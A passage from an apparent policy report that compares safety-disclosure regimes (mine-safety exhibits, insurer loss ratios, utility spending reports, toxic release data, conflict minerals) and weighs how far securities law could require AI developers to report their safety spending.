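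The exhibit repeats public facts, but it may still have an effect because it makes them easier to connect to the parent company. MSHA's database is organised by mine, and the owner it names is often a subsidiary or a joint venture. Someone who looked up the Bridger mine would have found the Bridger Coal Company, and would then have had to trace it through PacifiCorp and an energy holding company to Berkshire Hathaway. To judge Berkshire's whole record, they would have had to do this for every mine it owned. The exhibit collects the records in a report that analysts and journalists already read. It also puts the figures in front of the executives who certify the report each quarter.

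### Citations that do not survive

A mine operator can contest a citation, and MSHA or the tribunal sometimes withdraws it or reduces its severity. Barrick Gold, Freeport-McMoRan, Rio Tinto and the National Mining Association asked the SEC to let companies leave out citations that had been dismissed or reduced before they filed their reports. Barrick and the association also wanted to exclude penalties that were still in dispute. They argued that publishing these could damage a company's reputation before anyone had ruled on the case, which would in essence deny it due process. Their case was stronger because MSHA deletes vacated citations from its database, so a company's filing could show a violation that was no longer in the official record.

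The SEC replied that Section 1503 covers every citation and order a company receives, whatever happens to it later. Companies may add a note that a citation is contested or has been dismissed. Two unions argued that letting companies omit contested penalties would give them an incentive to contest more, adding to MSHA's backlog of cases. Chevron said it would be simpler to report every citation than to remove some later.

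The SEC's answer seems adequate for the annual table, because the explanation can appear next to the number. Form 8-K is a harder case, since investors may sell on news of an order that MSHA withdraws a week later. The SEC found that only five of the first 116 filings reported an order that MSHA had vacated within four business days. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how many orders were vacated later.

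### Injuries before and after

Christensen and colleagues tested whether the rule changed anything by comparing mines owned by registrants with mines owned by other companies from 2002 to 2013. Both groups had the same inspectors, safety law and public database, but only the registrants had to put their safety records into financial reports.

Suppose serious injuries fell from 1.6 to 1.2 per 200,000 hours worked at registrants' mines, and from 1.5 to 1.3 at the others. The second group's fall of 0.2 is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, through better equipment or tougher inspections, so only half of the first group's fall of 0.4 is attributed to the rule. The four economists used a statistical version of this comparison that measures each mine against its own past, so a mine that was always dangerous doesn't distort the result.

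The study identified 151 registrants that owned US mines. Half of them owned three mines or fewer, and only a third were mainly mining companies. The analysis of citations covered 2,726 mines owned by registrants and 23,533 others. The injury analysis left out very small mines, leaving 2,168 owned by registrants and 8,321 others. It counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week.

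*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports that citations, injuries and labour productivity all fell. The published abstract gives no percentages, so the figures in this table are from the 2016 working paper. The last column comes from a check that gives more weight to the non-registrants' mines that are most like registrants' mines.

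| Change at registrants' mines relative to others | Main estimate | Similar mines |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | –11 percent | –8 percent |
| Serious injuries and deaths per hour worked | –13 percent | –12 percent |
| Coal mined per hour worked | –7 percent | –6 percent |

The fall in injuries is roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time miners. The measure combines deaths with injuries, so it does not show how many lives, if any, the rule saved. In an earlier draft, Christensen and colleagues estimated that citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent and called the evidence on productivity only "suggestive".

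The safety improvement probably reduced productivity, which fell by about 7 percent. The data cover only coal mines, from 2006 on. The working paper's abstract gives the fall as 0.9 percent, but that figure is the rise in labour costs as a share of revenue, calculated from an assumed wage of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton. The four economists say they have no objective way to weigh the lost output against the avoided injuries, so they can't tell whether the rule was worth it overall.

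### Could something else explain it?

Besides leading to the disclosure rule, Upper Big Branch brought heavy press coverage and public anger, and inspectors may have become stricter. If these changes affected all mines equally, the comparison removes their effect. But they may have affected registrants more, perhaps because their mines were larger and better known.

Christensen and colleagues used an earlier disaster to test whether listed companies simply react more strongly to a scandal. In January 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine and another accident in West Virginia killed 14 miners, and Congress passed a new safety law that summer. Press coverage and internet searches jumped much as they did in 2010, but the 2006 law applied to all mines and required no reports to investors. Registrants' mines did not respond differently from the others. This counts against the scandal explanation,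 though it is only one episode, and MSHA may have enforced the law differently after 2010.

Registrants' mines are also larger than other mines, averaging about 77,000 hours of work a year against 21,000, and more of them are coal mines, 30 percent against 14 percent. The check on similar mines accounted for size, coal production, and whether a mine was underground, and the estimates shrank but did not disappear. This also makes it less likely that the results merely reflect a crackdown on large underground coal mines. They could still reflect a crackdown on mines with well-known owners, because the check didn't account for that.

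Trends are a better test than averages, and from 2002 to 2009 citations and injuries followed similar trends at the two groups of mines. The economists also considered whether private owners had cut safety spending after the 2008 financial crisis, which would make registrants look better by comparison, but found that most of the difference came from improvement at registrants' mines. They found no sign that registrants had sold their most dangerous mines to private owners more often, though registrants became slightly more likely to close such mines.

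Inspectors might have started marking serious violations as minor because they knew that serious citations would appear in a company's financial reports. If so, minor citations at registrants' mines should have risen, but they fell by about 6 percent, while serious citations fell by more than 20 percent. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. A little leniency is possible, but it can't easily explain a fall in both.

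Mine operators supply the injury figures and could under-report them. But Item 104 gave companies little new reason to do so, because it requires them to publish deaths but not injuries. False reporting can also bring up to five years in prison. The fall in injuries is therefore more convincing than the fall in citations, which companies had a direct reason to keep out of their reports.

### What investors did

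If investors punish unsafe companies, managers have a reason to improve safety. Christensen and colleagues looked for evidence of such punishment in share prices and mutual fund holdings.

Over the two days starting with the filing of a Form 8-K about a mine, the company's shares fell an average of 0.41 percent relative to the market. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the fall at 0.39 percent. Chance alone could produce a result this size a little less than one time in ten. The average fall was 0.77 percent for coal mines and about 2 percent for the first such filing by companies that filed several.

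A more telling comparison is between imminent danger orders issued before and after the rule. Before the rule, the orders appeared only on MSHA's website, and share prices barely moved in the next five trading days. Once companies also had to file a Form 8-K, prices fell by an average of 0.70 percent over five trading days. The information was equally public before and after, so the filing seems to have brought it to investors' attention. This result is also only weakly significant.

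Mutual funds cut their holdings in a company by 0.7 percent more in quarters when MSHA posted an imminent danger order against it. When the company also filed a Form 8-K, the cut was 1.6 percent. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut their holdings by a further 15.7 percent, but the study identified only 46 of these funds, which together held about 0.3 percent of the average company's shares. Sales that small probably can't account for the fall in prices.

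Three-quarters of the 151 companies never filed a Form 8-K about a mine during the study, so investors' reactions to a company's own 8-Ks can't explain any improvement at those companies. Fear of such a reaction, embarrassment, or the need to certify a table of violations every quarter might explain it, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters for AI because a private developer has no public share price, but its executives can be embarrassed as easily as a public company's.

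### An exhibit without inspectors

The mine study is better evidence that reporting changed what companies did than exists for either the EU Taxonomy or the cybersecurity rule. It has a comparison group, data from a long period before the rule, and an outcome that matters in itself. It is one study of one industry, but its result on injuries held up under some fairly demanding checks.

The rule relied on records that already existed. MSHA had decided what counted as a mine and given each one a number. Its inspectors visited on a schedule set by law and classified each violation, and an independent tribunal heard disputes. Companies only had to copy the results into a table. Frontier AI developers have no such inspectorate, so if a law required them to file their own version of Exhibit 95, they would have no inspection records to copy.

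Each developer would instead have to decide what counted as a violation and how serious it was. Suppose one developer tests its models every week and finds 40 failures, while another tests once a year and finds three. A table of failures would make the first look far more dangerous. The mine study avoided this problem by dividing citations by hours of inspection, which MSHA records for every mine. A similar table for AI would need an outside body that tested every developer's models on a common schedule and recorded how many hours it spent testing.

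If such a body existed, developers could put its findings in their financial reports at very little cost, and the law could require this of every registrant without a materiality test. A report on safety spending would be a poor substitute. Much of the cost of safer mining seems to have come from miners producing less coal per hour, which would not appear in any safety budget. Likewise, an AI developer that delayed a model for two months to fix a dangerous fault could bear a large cost and report almost no safety spending.

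## Choosing between spending, conduct and outcomes

A safety budget would not have shown whether fewer miners were getting hurt. Citations and injury counts have weaknesses too, so whoever drafts a mandate has to choose among imperfect measures. Drafters can compare them by asking whether an outsider can check the figure, whether readers can use it to compare firms, whether a firm can improve it without reducing the risk, and whether it predicts harm.

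### Health insurers and the 80 percent rule

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, requires insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. The share is called the medical loss ratio:

(medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums – taxes and regulatory fees)

Health insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on care and quality improvement, such as preventing medical errors and repeat hospital stays. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. Salaries for other work, advertising and profit must come out of the rest. Insurers calculate the share separately for each state and market, and since 2011 they have had to refund any shortfall to customers. Under the 80 percent minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care and quality improvement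 owes its customers $1.

Congress meant the rule to bring premiums down, but the rule gives the insurer with $79 of claims a reason to bargain less hard with hospitals. If care then costs more and its claims rise to $80, its ratio improves and it loses nothing, because it would have had to refund that dollar anyway. It also spends less on bargaining.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that medical claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. They compared insurers that had averaged less than the minimum before the rule with insurers that already met it. Their 2018 draft, which uses data from 2005 to 2013, reports that in the individual market the affected insurers' ratios rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, close to their average shortfall of about 8 points. The affected insurers' claims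 per customer rose by about 7 percent on average, and by more than 11 percent by 2013. Premiums may have dipped in the first year, but they found no lasting reduction. For employers' policies, the estimated rise in claims was only 2 percent, and imprecise.

Relabelling can't explain much of this. Spending on quality improvement, the obvious category in which to hide office costs, was only about 1 percent of premiums. Other parts of the health reform took effect around the same time and might have brought in sicker customers. But even if the affected insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, the newcomers would have had to cost 42 percent more to insure than existing customers to explain the rise.

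The extra claims may reflect more generous cover or insurers paying higher prices for the same care, and the data can't separate the two. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had very likely lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs. The federal agency that runs the rule cites higher ratios as evidence of the rule's success, but a higher ratio is consistent with either explanation.

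An AI developer that had to spend a minimum share of its budget on safety could meet the requirement by paying more for the same work. It would have less reason to do this if it only had to publish the share, as companies do with the EU Taxonomy ratios.

### A utility explains its spending

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, can collect from customers, based partly on forecasts of what safety work will cost. Once the CPUC has approved the amount, PG&E can spend much of this money on other things, unlike the money in a nuclear decommissioning fund. PG&E therefore has to file a Risk Spending Accountability Report each year, which compares its actual spending on safety, reliability and maintenance with what the CPUC approved.

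The utility must explain any large difference, in either direction. For operating expenditure, "large" means more than $10 million, or more than both $5 million and 20 percent. The dollar thresholds for capital expenditure are twice as high. PG&E must also explain a difference of more than 20 percent in the amount of work, such as the number of repairs, where it has those figures.

In 2024 PG&E spent $15.8 billion against an approved $13.7 billion, or 15.4 percent too much, according to the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). That total includes computer systems and employee benefits, so it reveals little about safety. The individual programmes are more informative:

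| Programme | Approved | Spent | PG&E's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn overhead equipment | $144.9 million | $252.2 million | Each job cost more |
| Repairing overhead equipment | $22.1 million | $139.9 million | More jobs, and each cost more |
| Emergency preparedness | $196.5 million | $41.1 million | Costs moved to new accounting codes |
| Replacing deteriorated overhead wires | $46.9 million | $4.9 million | Money went to more urgent work |

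PG&E spent 74 percent more than budgeted on worn equipment, but each job cost $14,149 instead of the budgeted $7,415. Dividing spending by cost per job implies that PG&E did about 9 percent fewer jobs than the budget assumed. The same calculation for repairs gives about 2.4 times as many jobs as planned, at 2.6 times the price. A reader who saw only the spending would know that both programmes were over budget, but not that only one of them did more work than planned.

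The apparent 79 percent cut in emergency preparedness was mostly an accounting change. After applying for the budget, PG&E created new codes for wildfire work and recorded many of the costs under them.

The shortfall on deteriorated wires was real. PG&E first told the CPUC's staff that it had shifted its priorities to strengthening other lines. It then said the money had mainly gone to emergency replacements, extra capacity and poles, but did not say how much went to each. The staff concluded that without those amounts, nobody could verify whether the decision was prudent. They also asked when PG&E would finish the postponed work. PG&E declined to answer, citing an earlier CPUC decision against requiring formal action plans, but the staff said they had asked only for an estimated date.

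As a remedy, the staff made recommendations for future reports. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, wanted the CPUC to order a plan with deadlines. Whether the CPUC checks the spending itself is also in dispute. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) argues that the CPUC does not regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorised. Ava is a local public electricity supplier and has an interest in the matter. The CPUC has since published its *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (2026) of some of PG&E's 2024 accounts, but these accounts cover only part of the budget.

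### Pounds of chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory requires American factories to report their chemical releases rather than their spending or violations. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way. The plant reports how many pounds it released into air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The EPA publishes each plant's figures, whereas the Census Bureau kept the PACE responses secret.

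The law that created the inventory set no limits on releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, but it is harder to interpret than the fall in mining injuries because no comparable group of factories was exempt from reporting, and other pollution laws became stricter over the same period.

Some of the reported fall may also not be real. Plants don't have to install monitors to comply, so many of their figures are estimates, and a new method of estimation can lower the figure without any change in emissions. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors. The monitors did not always show drops as large as the plants reported. For lead and nitric acid, the plants' figures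 also had an unusual pattern of first digits, which can be a sign of inaccurate reporting.

Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate the decline in releases. If a plant cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, it can stop reporting, and its releases seem to drop to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Part of the national fall was probably real, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of it the inventory caused.

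Pounds are also an imperfect measure of harm. A pound of mercury is far more dangerous than a pound of ammonia, and either does more damage next to a town than in a desert. A factory could lower its total by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one.

### How the measures compare

None of the three kinds of measure passes all four tests.

| | Spending | Conduct | Outcomes |
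|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check it? | The payment, yes; its purpose, often not | Yes, if outsiders inspect | Deaths, yes; estimated releases, much less |
| Can readers compare firms? | Only with shared definitions | Only if all face similar scrutiny | Yes, after allowing for size, if the harm is common |
| Can it improve while the risk stays the same? | Yes, by paying more for the same work | Yes, by doing whatever the rule counts | Yes, through under-reporting or luck |
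| Does it predict harm? | Weakly, though a sudden cut may be a warning | If the rule covers the real causes | If the harm is frequent |

Citations and injuries fell together in the mine study, which favors conduct measures, but government inspectors decided what to cite in those mines. A firm that helps define the conduct that counts has more room to choose the easy parts. PG&E, for example, promised to complete 25,000 more repair orders in a year than it created. A utility can meet such a target by repairing more equipment, fixing the simplest faults first, or having its inspectors record fewer faults. This is a criticism of the target rather than of PG&E, which does seem to have done far more repairs than planned.

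A developer that had to run ten specified tests on each model could similarly get very good at those ten. Changing the tests often would help, but each change would make results harder to compare from year to year.

Outcome measures avoid this problem because they count what people care about. They work for mining, where thousands of mines have enough injuries each year for economists to measure a 13 percent change. They are much less useful for rare catastrophes. The CPUC (2025) reports that Southern California Edison, another utility, objected to a proposed table of outcomes because dams fail so seldom that the table would be full of zeros.

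Those zeros are weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The careless developer then has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Someone who starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be either should still put the chance that it is careless at 48 percent after ten clean years. They would need to see about 243 clean years to bring that down to 10 percent.

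Counting smaller incidents helps if they have the same causes as the catastrophe. Fallen power lines, for example, are fairly common and sometimes start fires. For AI, it is much less clear which small failures are early signs of a very large one.

### What a sudden cut can show

The best argument for reporting inputs is that a firm can cut its safety resources well before anyone gets hurt. If a utility stops replacing old wires, the wires may hold for several years, but the drop in spending will appear in the next annual report.

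According to the Public Advocates Office, PG&E underspent on replacing deteriorated wires in California by $101 million from 2020 to 2024 and failed to complete the programme in any of the five years. An independent safety monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles needed each year. The Office argues that this neglect caused more wires to fail and fall, which led to about $220 million of overspending on emergency replacements in 2024 alone. The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. The programme also covers areas outside the main fire zones, so PG&E may have had good reason to put other work first.

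Spending figures are more useful for comparing a firm with its own plan than for comparing firms with each other. PG&E and the CPUC could see that $4.9 million was much less than $46.9 million without an industry-wide definition of safety. Both figures used the same definition of the work, which avoided most of the problems with joint costs and denominators. Such a comparison would show just as clearly that an AI developer had moved half its safety researchers to product work, even if outsiders disagreed about who counts as a safety researcher.

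Looking for cuts in spending would not identify a firm whose safety budget was low from the start. It also produces false alarms, such as the cut in emergency preparedness, and a firm that finds a cheaper way of doing the same work will look as though it is neglecting safety. A cut is therefore a good reason to ask the firm for an explanation, but a poor basis for a fine.

### Why several measures may work better

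A combination of measures can work better than any single one because distorting one figure often shows up in another. If a firm pays more for the same work, the cost per job rises. If it picks easy jobs, the number of jobs goes up but accidents don't fall. In PG&E's case, low spending on wires could be thrift, and high emergency costs could be due to bad weather. But those explanations are much less plausible when one programme spends little and replaces too few miles of wire while a second, which replaces wires after they fail, is far over budget.

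California already collects several kinds of measure. PG&E files a separate *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2025), which covers power cuts as well as serious injuries and deaths among employees, contractors and the public. In 2014 the CPUC proposed a Risk Mitigation Accountability Report, which would compare the risk reduction a utility had promised with what it achieved. As of August 2025, the CPUC was still designing the report.

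The delay is partly because nobody can observe a reduction in risk directly. Sempra, which owns two Californian utilities, objected that the report would compare one estimate with another. The consumer group TURN accepted that a year's accidents do not reveal the true reduction in risk, but still wanted utilities to explain why results differed from their forecasts. TURN has the stronger argument, provided that readers do not treat these explanations as measurements. The CPUC's staff also proposed that utilities separate real changes in risk from changes in their computer models, since otherwise a utility could appear safer just by updating its model.

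If a project reduces several risks, the CPUC (2025) requires the utility to assign the whole cost to the risk the project reduces most. This prevents the double counting that several rules like the SEC's weather note could have caused. But it overstates what the utility spends on the main risk and shows none of the project's cost under the others, even if the project reduces them almost as much.

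Using several measures takes a lot of work. PG&E's spending report for 2025 runs to 362 pages, according to California Regulatory Intelligence, a trade news service. The CPUC's staff took more than four months to review the report for 2024, and PG&E had to correct several tables during the review. This work is a greater burden for small firms. Energy Central's *New Rulemakings at the CPUC* reports that the CPUC is considering whether to require spending reports from two small gas utilities too.

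More measures also give a firm more chances to advertise whichever one looks best. The CPUC's thresholds limit this somewhat because they determine which differences the firm has to explain. A mandate could keep the list short by requiring only a few spending lines, the work each one paid for, and incidents that outsiders can verify. It would also have to make the firm state where the money went when it cut a programme, information PG&E did not provide.

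## Disclosure for investors and disclosure for the public

A report on safety spending can help investors judge what might change the value of their shares, and help the public judge how the company might harm them, whether or not its shareholders lose money. A legislature can base a disclosure mandate on either group's interests, and that choice affects who has to report, what they report and who enforces the duty.

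| | For investors | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that sell securities to the public | Anyone who creates the risk |
| Threshold | Importance to a reasonable investor | Size of the hazard |
| Place of publication | Annual report or prospectus | Public database |
| Enforcer | SEC, and shareholders who sue | The agency that regulates the risk |

The SEC's rule on pollution control spending is disclosure for investors. A large registrant can leave out the cost of a glassworks' filter as immaterial, and a family-owned glassworks with an identical chimney files nothing. The Toxics Release Inventory is disclosure for the public, because it covers a plant regardless of who owns it.

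Enforcement differs too. A shareholder who lost money because a company hid a material cost may be able to sue under securities law, but someone who lives near the company's smokestack and owns no shares generally can't.

### What the securities statutes allow

Reformers might use the SEC to inform both investors and the public, since it already collects and publishes company reports. Whether the SEC can require this disclosure without new legislation depends on a few phrases in laws Congress passed in the 1930s.

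The Securities Act of 1933 governs the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. The Act lists 32 required items, such as the company's business and its directors' pay, and lets the SEC require other information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs the annual and quarterly reports that companies file afterward. Its provision on these reports mentions the protection of investors and fair dealing in the security, but not the public interest.

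On the broadest reading, the word "or" in the 1933 Act gives the SEC two separate grounds for requiring disclosure, so it could make companies disclose their safety budgets solely for the public's benefit. The SEC did not go that far even in 2024, when it justified its climate rule mainly by saying that investors considered the information important and needed to be able to compare companies. That is still a broad reading of its powers, because almost any information is important to some investors.

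The current SEC reads the same words narrowly. It argues that any new item must resemble those Congress listed, which describe a company's business or finances. It cites a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute are not "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". It also points out that Congress told it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation when it judges the public interest, which suggests that Congress had well-functioning markets in mind. The SEC also argues that investor demand isn't enough to justify a new item, because the agency could then require disclosure on virtually any topic.

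The SEC has the better argument about "public interest", since courts have long read the phrase this way in other statutes. Its claim that new items must resemble the old ones is weaker. The words "of comparable character" come from a part of the 1934 Act about replacing items that don't apply to a class of company. The clause in the 1933 Act that lets the SEC add items doesn't contain those words, so the SEC has to infer the limit from context. A court might accept that inference, but none has ruled on it for the climate rule.

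Even the broad reading would be of limited help to someone who wanted a yearly safety figure, because the figure would go in the annual report, and the provision on annual reports is the one that leaves out the public interest.

Congress could avoid the dispute by specifically mandating the disclosure. When the SEC turned down the NRDC's request for broad environmental disclosure in 1975, it said that it generally could not use disclosure to promote unrelated social goals without a specific mandate from Congress. It repeated this view in 2016.

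### Congress orders a report on Congo

Congress gave the SEC such a mandate in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the same law that requires the mine safety exhibit. Section 1502 concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which some armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sell or tax to fund their fighting. The SEC's 2012 disclosure rule is meant to promote peace and security in the country's east, where about 120 armed groups have operated (GAO 2024).

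A company that needs any of the four minerals for its products must make a good-faith effort to find out which country they came from, and report the result to the SEC on a separate form. The rule also requires some companies to trace the source and chain of custody of their minerals and publish a longer report. But in April 2017, after a court found part of the rule unconstitutional on free-speech grounds, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped this tracing and reporting. That policy still applies, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

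The conflict-minerals law does not penalise a company for buying minerals that financed a war, provided it reports what it found. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, in 2022, 51 percent of the companies that filed reports initially determined that their minerals might have come from Congo or its neighbours, and 53 percent of those that investigated further could not determine the origin. The number of companies filing had fallen from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005.

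When it adopted the rule, the SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion on these reports at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. Its estimate for the mine safety exhibit was a tiny fraction of that.

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the conflict minerals disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and concluded that it likely had no effect in adjoining countries. *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Haven't Brought Peace to the DRC* (2024), a post on a securities law blog, interprets GAO's data as showing that the rule contributed to the spread of violence at some mines.

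A disclosure rule could backfire. Suppose a phone maker can't tell whether its Congolese tin came from an honest mine or one that a militia controls. The easiest way to get a clean report is to buy tin from another continent. The honest miners then lose a customer too, and the militia may switch to a mineral that is easier to smuggle.

The SEC's staff stopped enforcing the most demanding part of the rule in 2017, so GAO's findings do not show that a better rule would also have failed. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), French Hill and Bill Huizenga, quote a critic who blames the original law, the SEC's rules and the companies' compliance efforts for filings that contain too little information to work as intended. Yet the two leaders want less disclosure. In June 2026 they asked President Trump to revise or waive the requirements, which the law allows if he determines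 that doing so serves national security. They argue that the rule has helped China gain influence over African minerals and produced "unintended humanitarian consequences", according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access to mineral* (2026).

The mine safety rule also had a social aim, and injuries fell more at the mines it covered than at other mines. The two rules differ most in what companies had to find out. Mining companies copied inspectors' findings about mines they ran themselves, while phone makers had to investigate mines in a war zone through several layers of suppliers. A report on an AI developer's safety spending would be more like the mining case because the developer controls the records, although no inspector has checked them.

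### Effects on the firm and effects of the firm

The EU combines the two grounds in one test, double materiality. A company covered by the EU's sustainability reporting law must report a topic if it could materially affect the company's finances, or if the company materially affects people or the environment. The glassworks would have to report serious harm from its dust even if the cost of preventing it made no difference to shareholders.

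The EU's reporting standards require companies to judge a harmful effect by how serious and widespread it is and how hard it would be to put right. If the harm has not happened yet, its likelihood counts too. These criteria would suit a possible AI catastrophe better than a test of what investors consider important. But the company makes the judgement, as it does under the American test, so a developer that sincerely believes its models are safe could conclude that it has little to report.

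The recent cuts kept this double test but applied it to far fewer companies. An AI developer in Paris with €2 billion in turnover but only 600 employees would now fall below the staff threshold, however capable its models were. The EU chose its size thresholds to limit the burden of reporting, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a company could do.

### Atkins's review of Regulation S-K

US policy is moving further towards the investor-only view. Atkins ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which he said had grown enormously. In January 2026 he asked the public how to change it so that companies disclose only material information. He relies on the Supreme Court's warning in *TSC v. Northway* about trivial information.

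By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters. A few proposed a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit information that Regulation S-K requires if it is immaterial to the company's investors. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, said this might help, because the SEC can't ensure that every item will be material for every company. He expects market demand to produce whatever else investors want. He also blames companies for some of the unnecessary disclosure, since many copy their competitors' disclosures without considering whether they need them.

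Atkins defines materiality more narrowly than the Court did. He says information must at least help investors evaluate financial returns, and that "double materiality" has no basis in the case law. The Court's test does not mention returns, and *TSC* concerned a shareholder vote. Still, most investors want to make money, and a test that covered anything a shareholder might care about when voting would exclude very little.

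Since the review began, the SEC has made proposals on more than the climate rule and executive pay. On 19 May it proposed extending to most public companies the lighter disclosure requirements that already apply to smaller ones (Baker McKenzie, 2026). On 16 September it proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put certain shareholder proposals to a vote (Atkins, 2026, *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*). It has not yet published its broader rewrite of Regulation S-K.

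One reason investors have to object to a materiality overlay is that they need to compare companies. The SEC acknowledges that supporters of the climate rule expected mandatory disclosure to make information more reliable and easier to compare. Under an overlay, investors would often have to guess what a missing figure meant, as they do with blank R&D figures.

Relying on market demand also works better if investors have a way to make demands. Large funds can ask executives in private, but small shareholders have mainly had to use shareholder proposals, which Rule 14a-8 protects. Atkins replies that a few activists have abused the process. One person was the sole or lead sponsor of about 41 percent of the proposals that went to a vote in the year to June 2026, and only 8 percent of that person's proposals won a majority. The complaint is fair, but abolishing the rule would also remove a way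 for shareholders to ask an AI company for its safety budget.

A more basic objection is that many investors own shares in nearly every listed company. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 percent of an AI developer and 1 percent of every other listed company. The developer saves $1 billion by neglecting safety, and the resulting accident costs the other companies $3 billion that they never recover. The fund gains $10 million on the developer and loses $30 million on the rest. The developer's safety spending affects the fund's overall returns, but Atkins's SEC considers only the return from the company making the disclosure.

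### Who would bear the loss from an AI catastrophe?

For AI, considering only investors leaves out most of the people at risk. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the total.

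Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $2 billion a year. This would prevent $10 billion of expected damage a year but save shareholders only $250 million. Investors who cared only about the value of their shares would prefer that the company not spend the money. If a mandate made the company publish its safety budget, they might push for cuts.

The counterargument is that safety is already material to investors because accidents lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. This is convincing for smaller accidents. If a model caused $5 billion of damage and a court made the developer pay for it all, shareholders would bear the cost. They could lose much more if large customers then switched to a competitor. A developer that is a registrant would already have to discuss such a risk if it was material, but not necessarily what it spends on reducing it.

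The argument gets weaker as the possible harm grows. A catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage would wipe out the developer's shareholders, so as shareholders they would gain nothing from keeping the damage to $1 trillion rather than $20 trillion. Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to a particular developer and win in court, which could be difficult if thousands of people had modified or misused the model.

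Securities rules apply only to registrants, so they would miss some developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken steps towards public listings, but other developers may stay private or be based abroad. Atkins says the number of public companies has fallen by 40 percent over the past few decades, and wants to cut disclosure partly to reverse this. A safety mandate that applied only to registrants would add to the cost of going public, and a developer with an embarrassingly small safety budget would have the most reason to stay private. A law with a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would cover such a developer whether or not it sold shares to the public.

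## Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

A law that covered every AI developer above a computing threshold would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. The social media company X, the drug industry and xAI have all used it to challenge state reporting laws, with different results. The outcome depends mostly on what a law makes the company say. Courts are fairly likely to uphold a requirement to report a figure from the company's own records, but not a requirement to state an opinion.

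### Three levels of review

A judge first asks whether the required statement is commercial speech. Advertisements are the standard example, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, also counts facts that help people decide on an actual or potential purchase.

When the government compels a statement that is not commercial, it normally has to pass strict scrutiny, and it usually loses. For commercial speech, the default is the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. A more lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because a seller has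 little legitimate interest in withholding plain facts about his services from customers.

| | Strict scrutiny | *Central Hudson* | *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Opinions and other noncommercial statements | Commercial speech in general | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures |
| The government's goal must be | Compelling | Substantial | Legitimate (the Ninth Circuit asks for substantial) |
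| The law must | Be narrowly tailored, with no less restrictive way to reach the goal | Directly advance the goal and go no further than necessary | Be reasonably related to the goal and not unduly burdensome |

Judges who apply *Central Hudson* ask for a reasonable fit between the law and its goal rather than a perfect one. The government must still provide evidence that the harm is real and that its rule "will significantly alleviate" it, according to a ruling on California's recycling labels quoted in the blog post *dct strikes down California's new recyclability law on vagueness/1A grounds*. It can rely on studies from other places, and sometimes on history or common sense.

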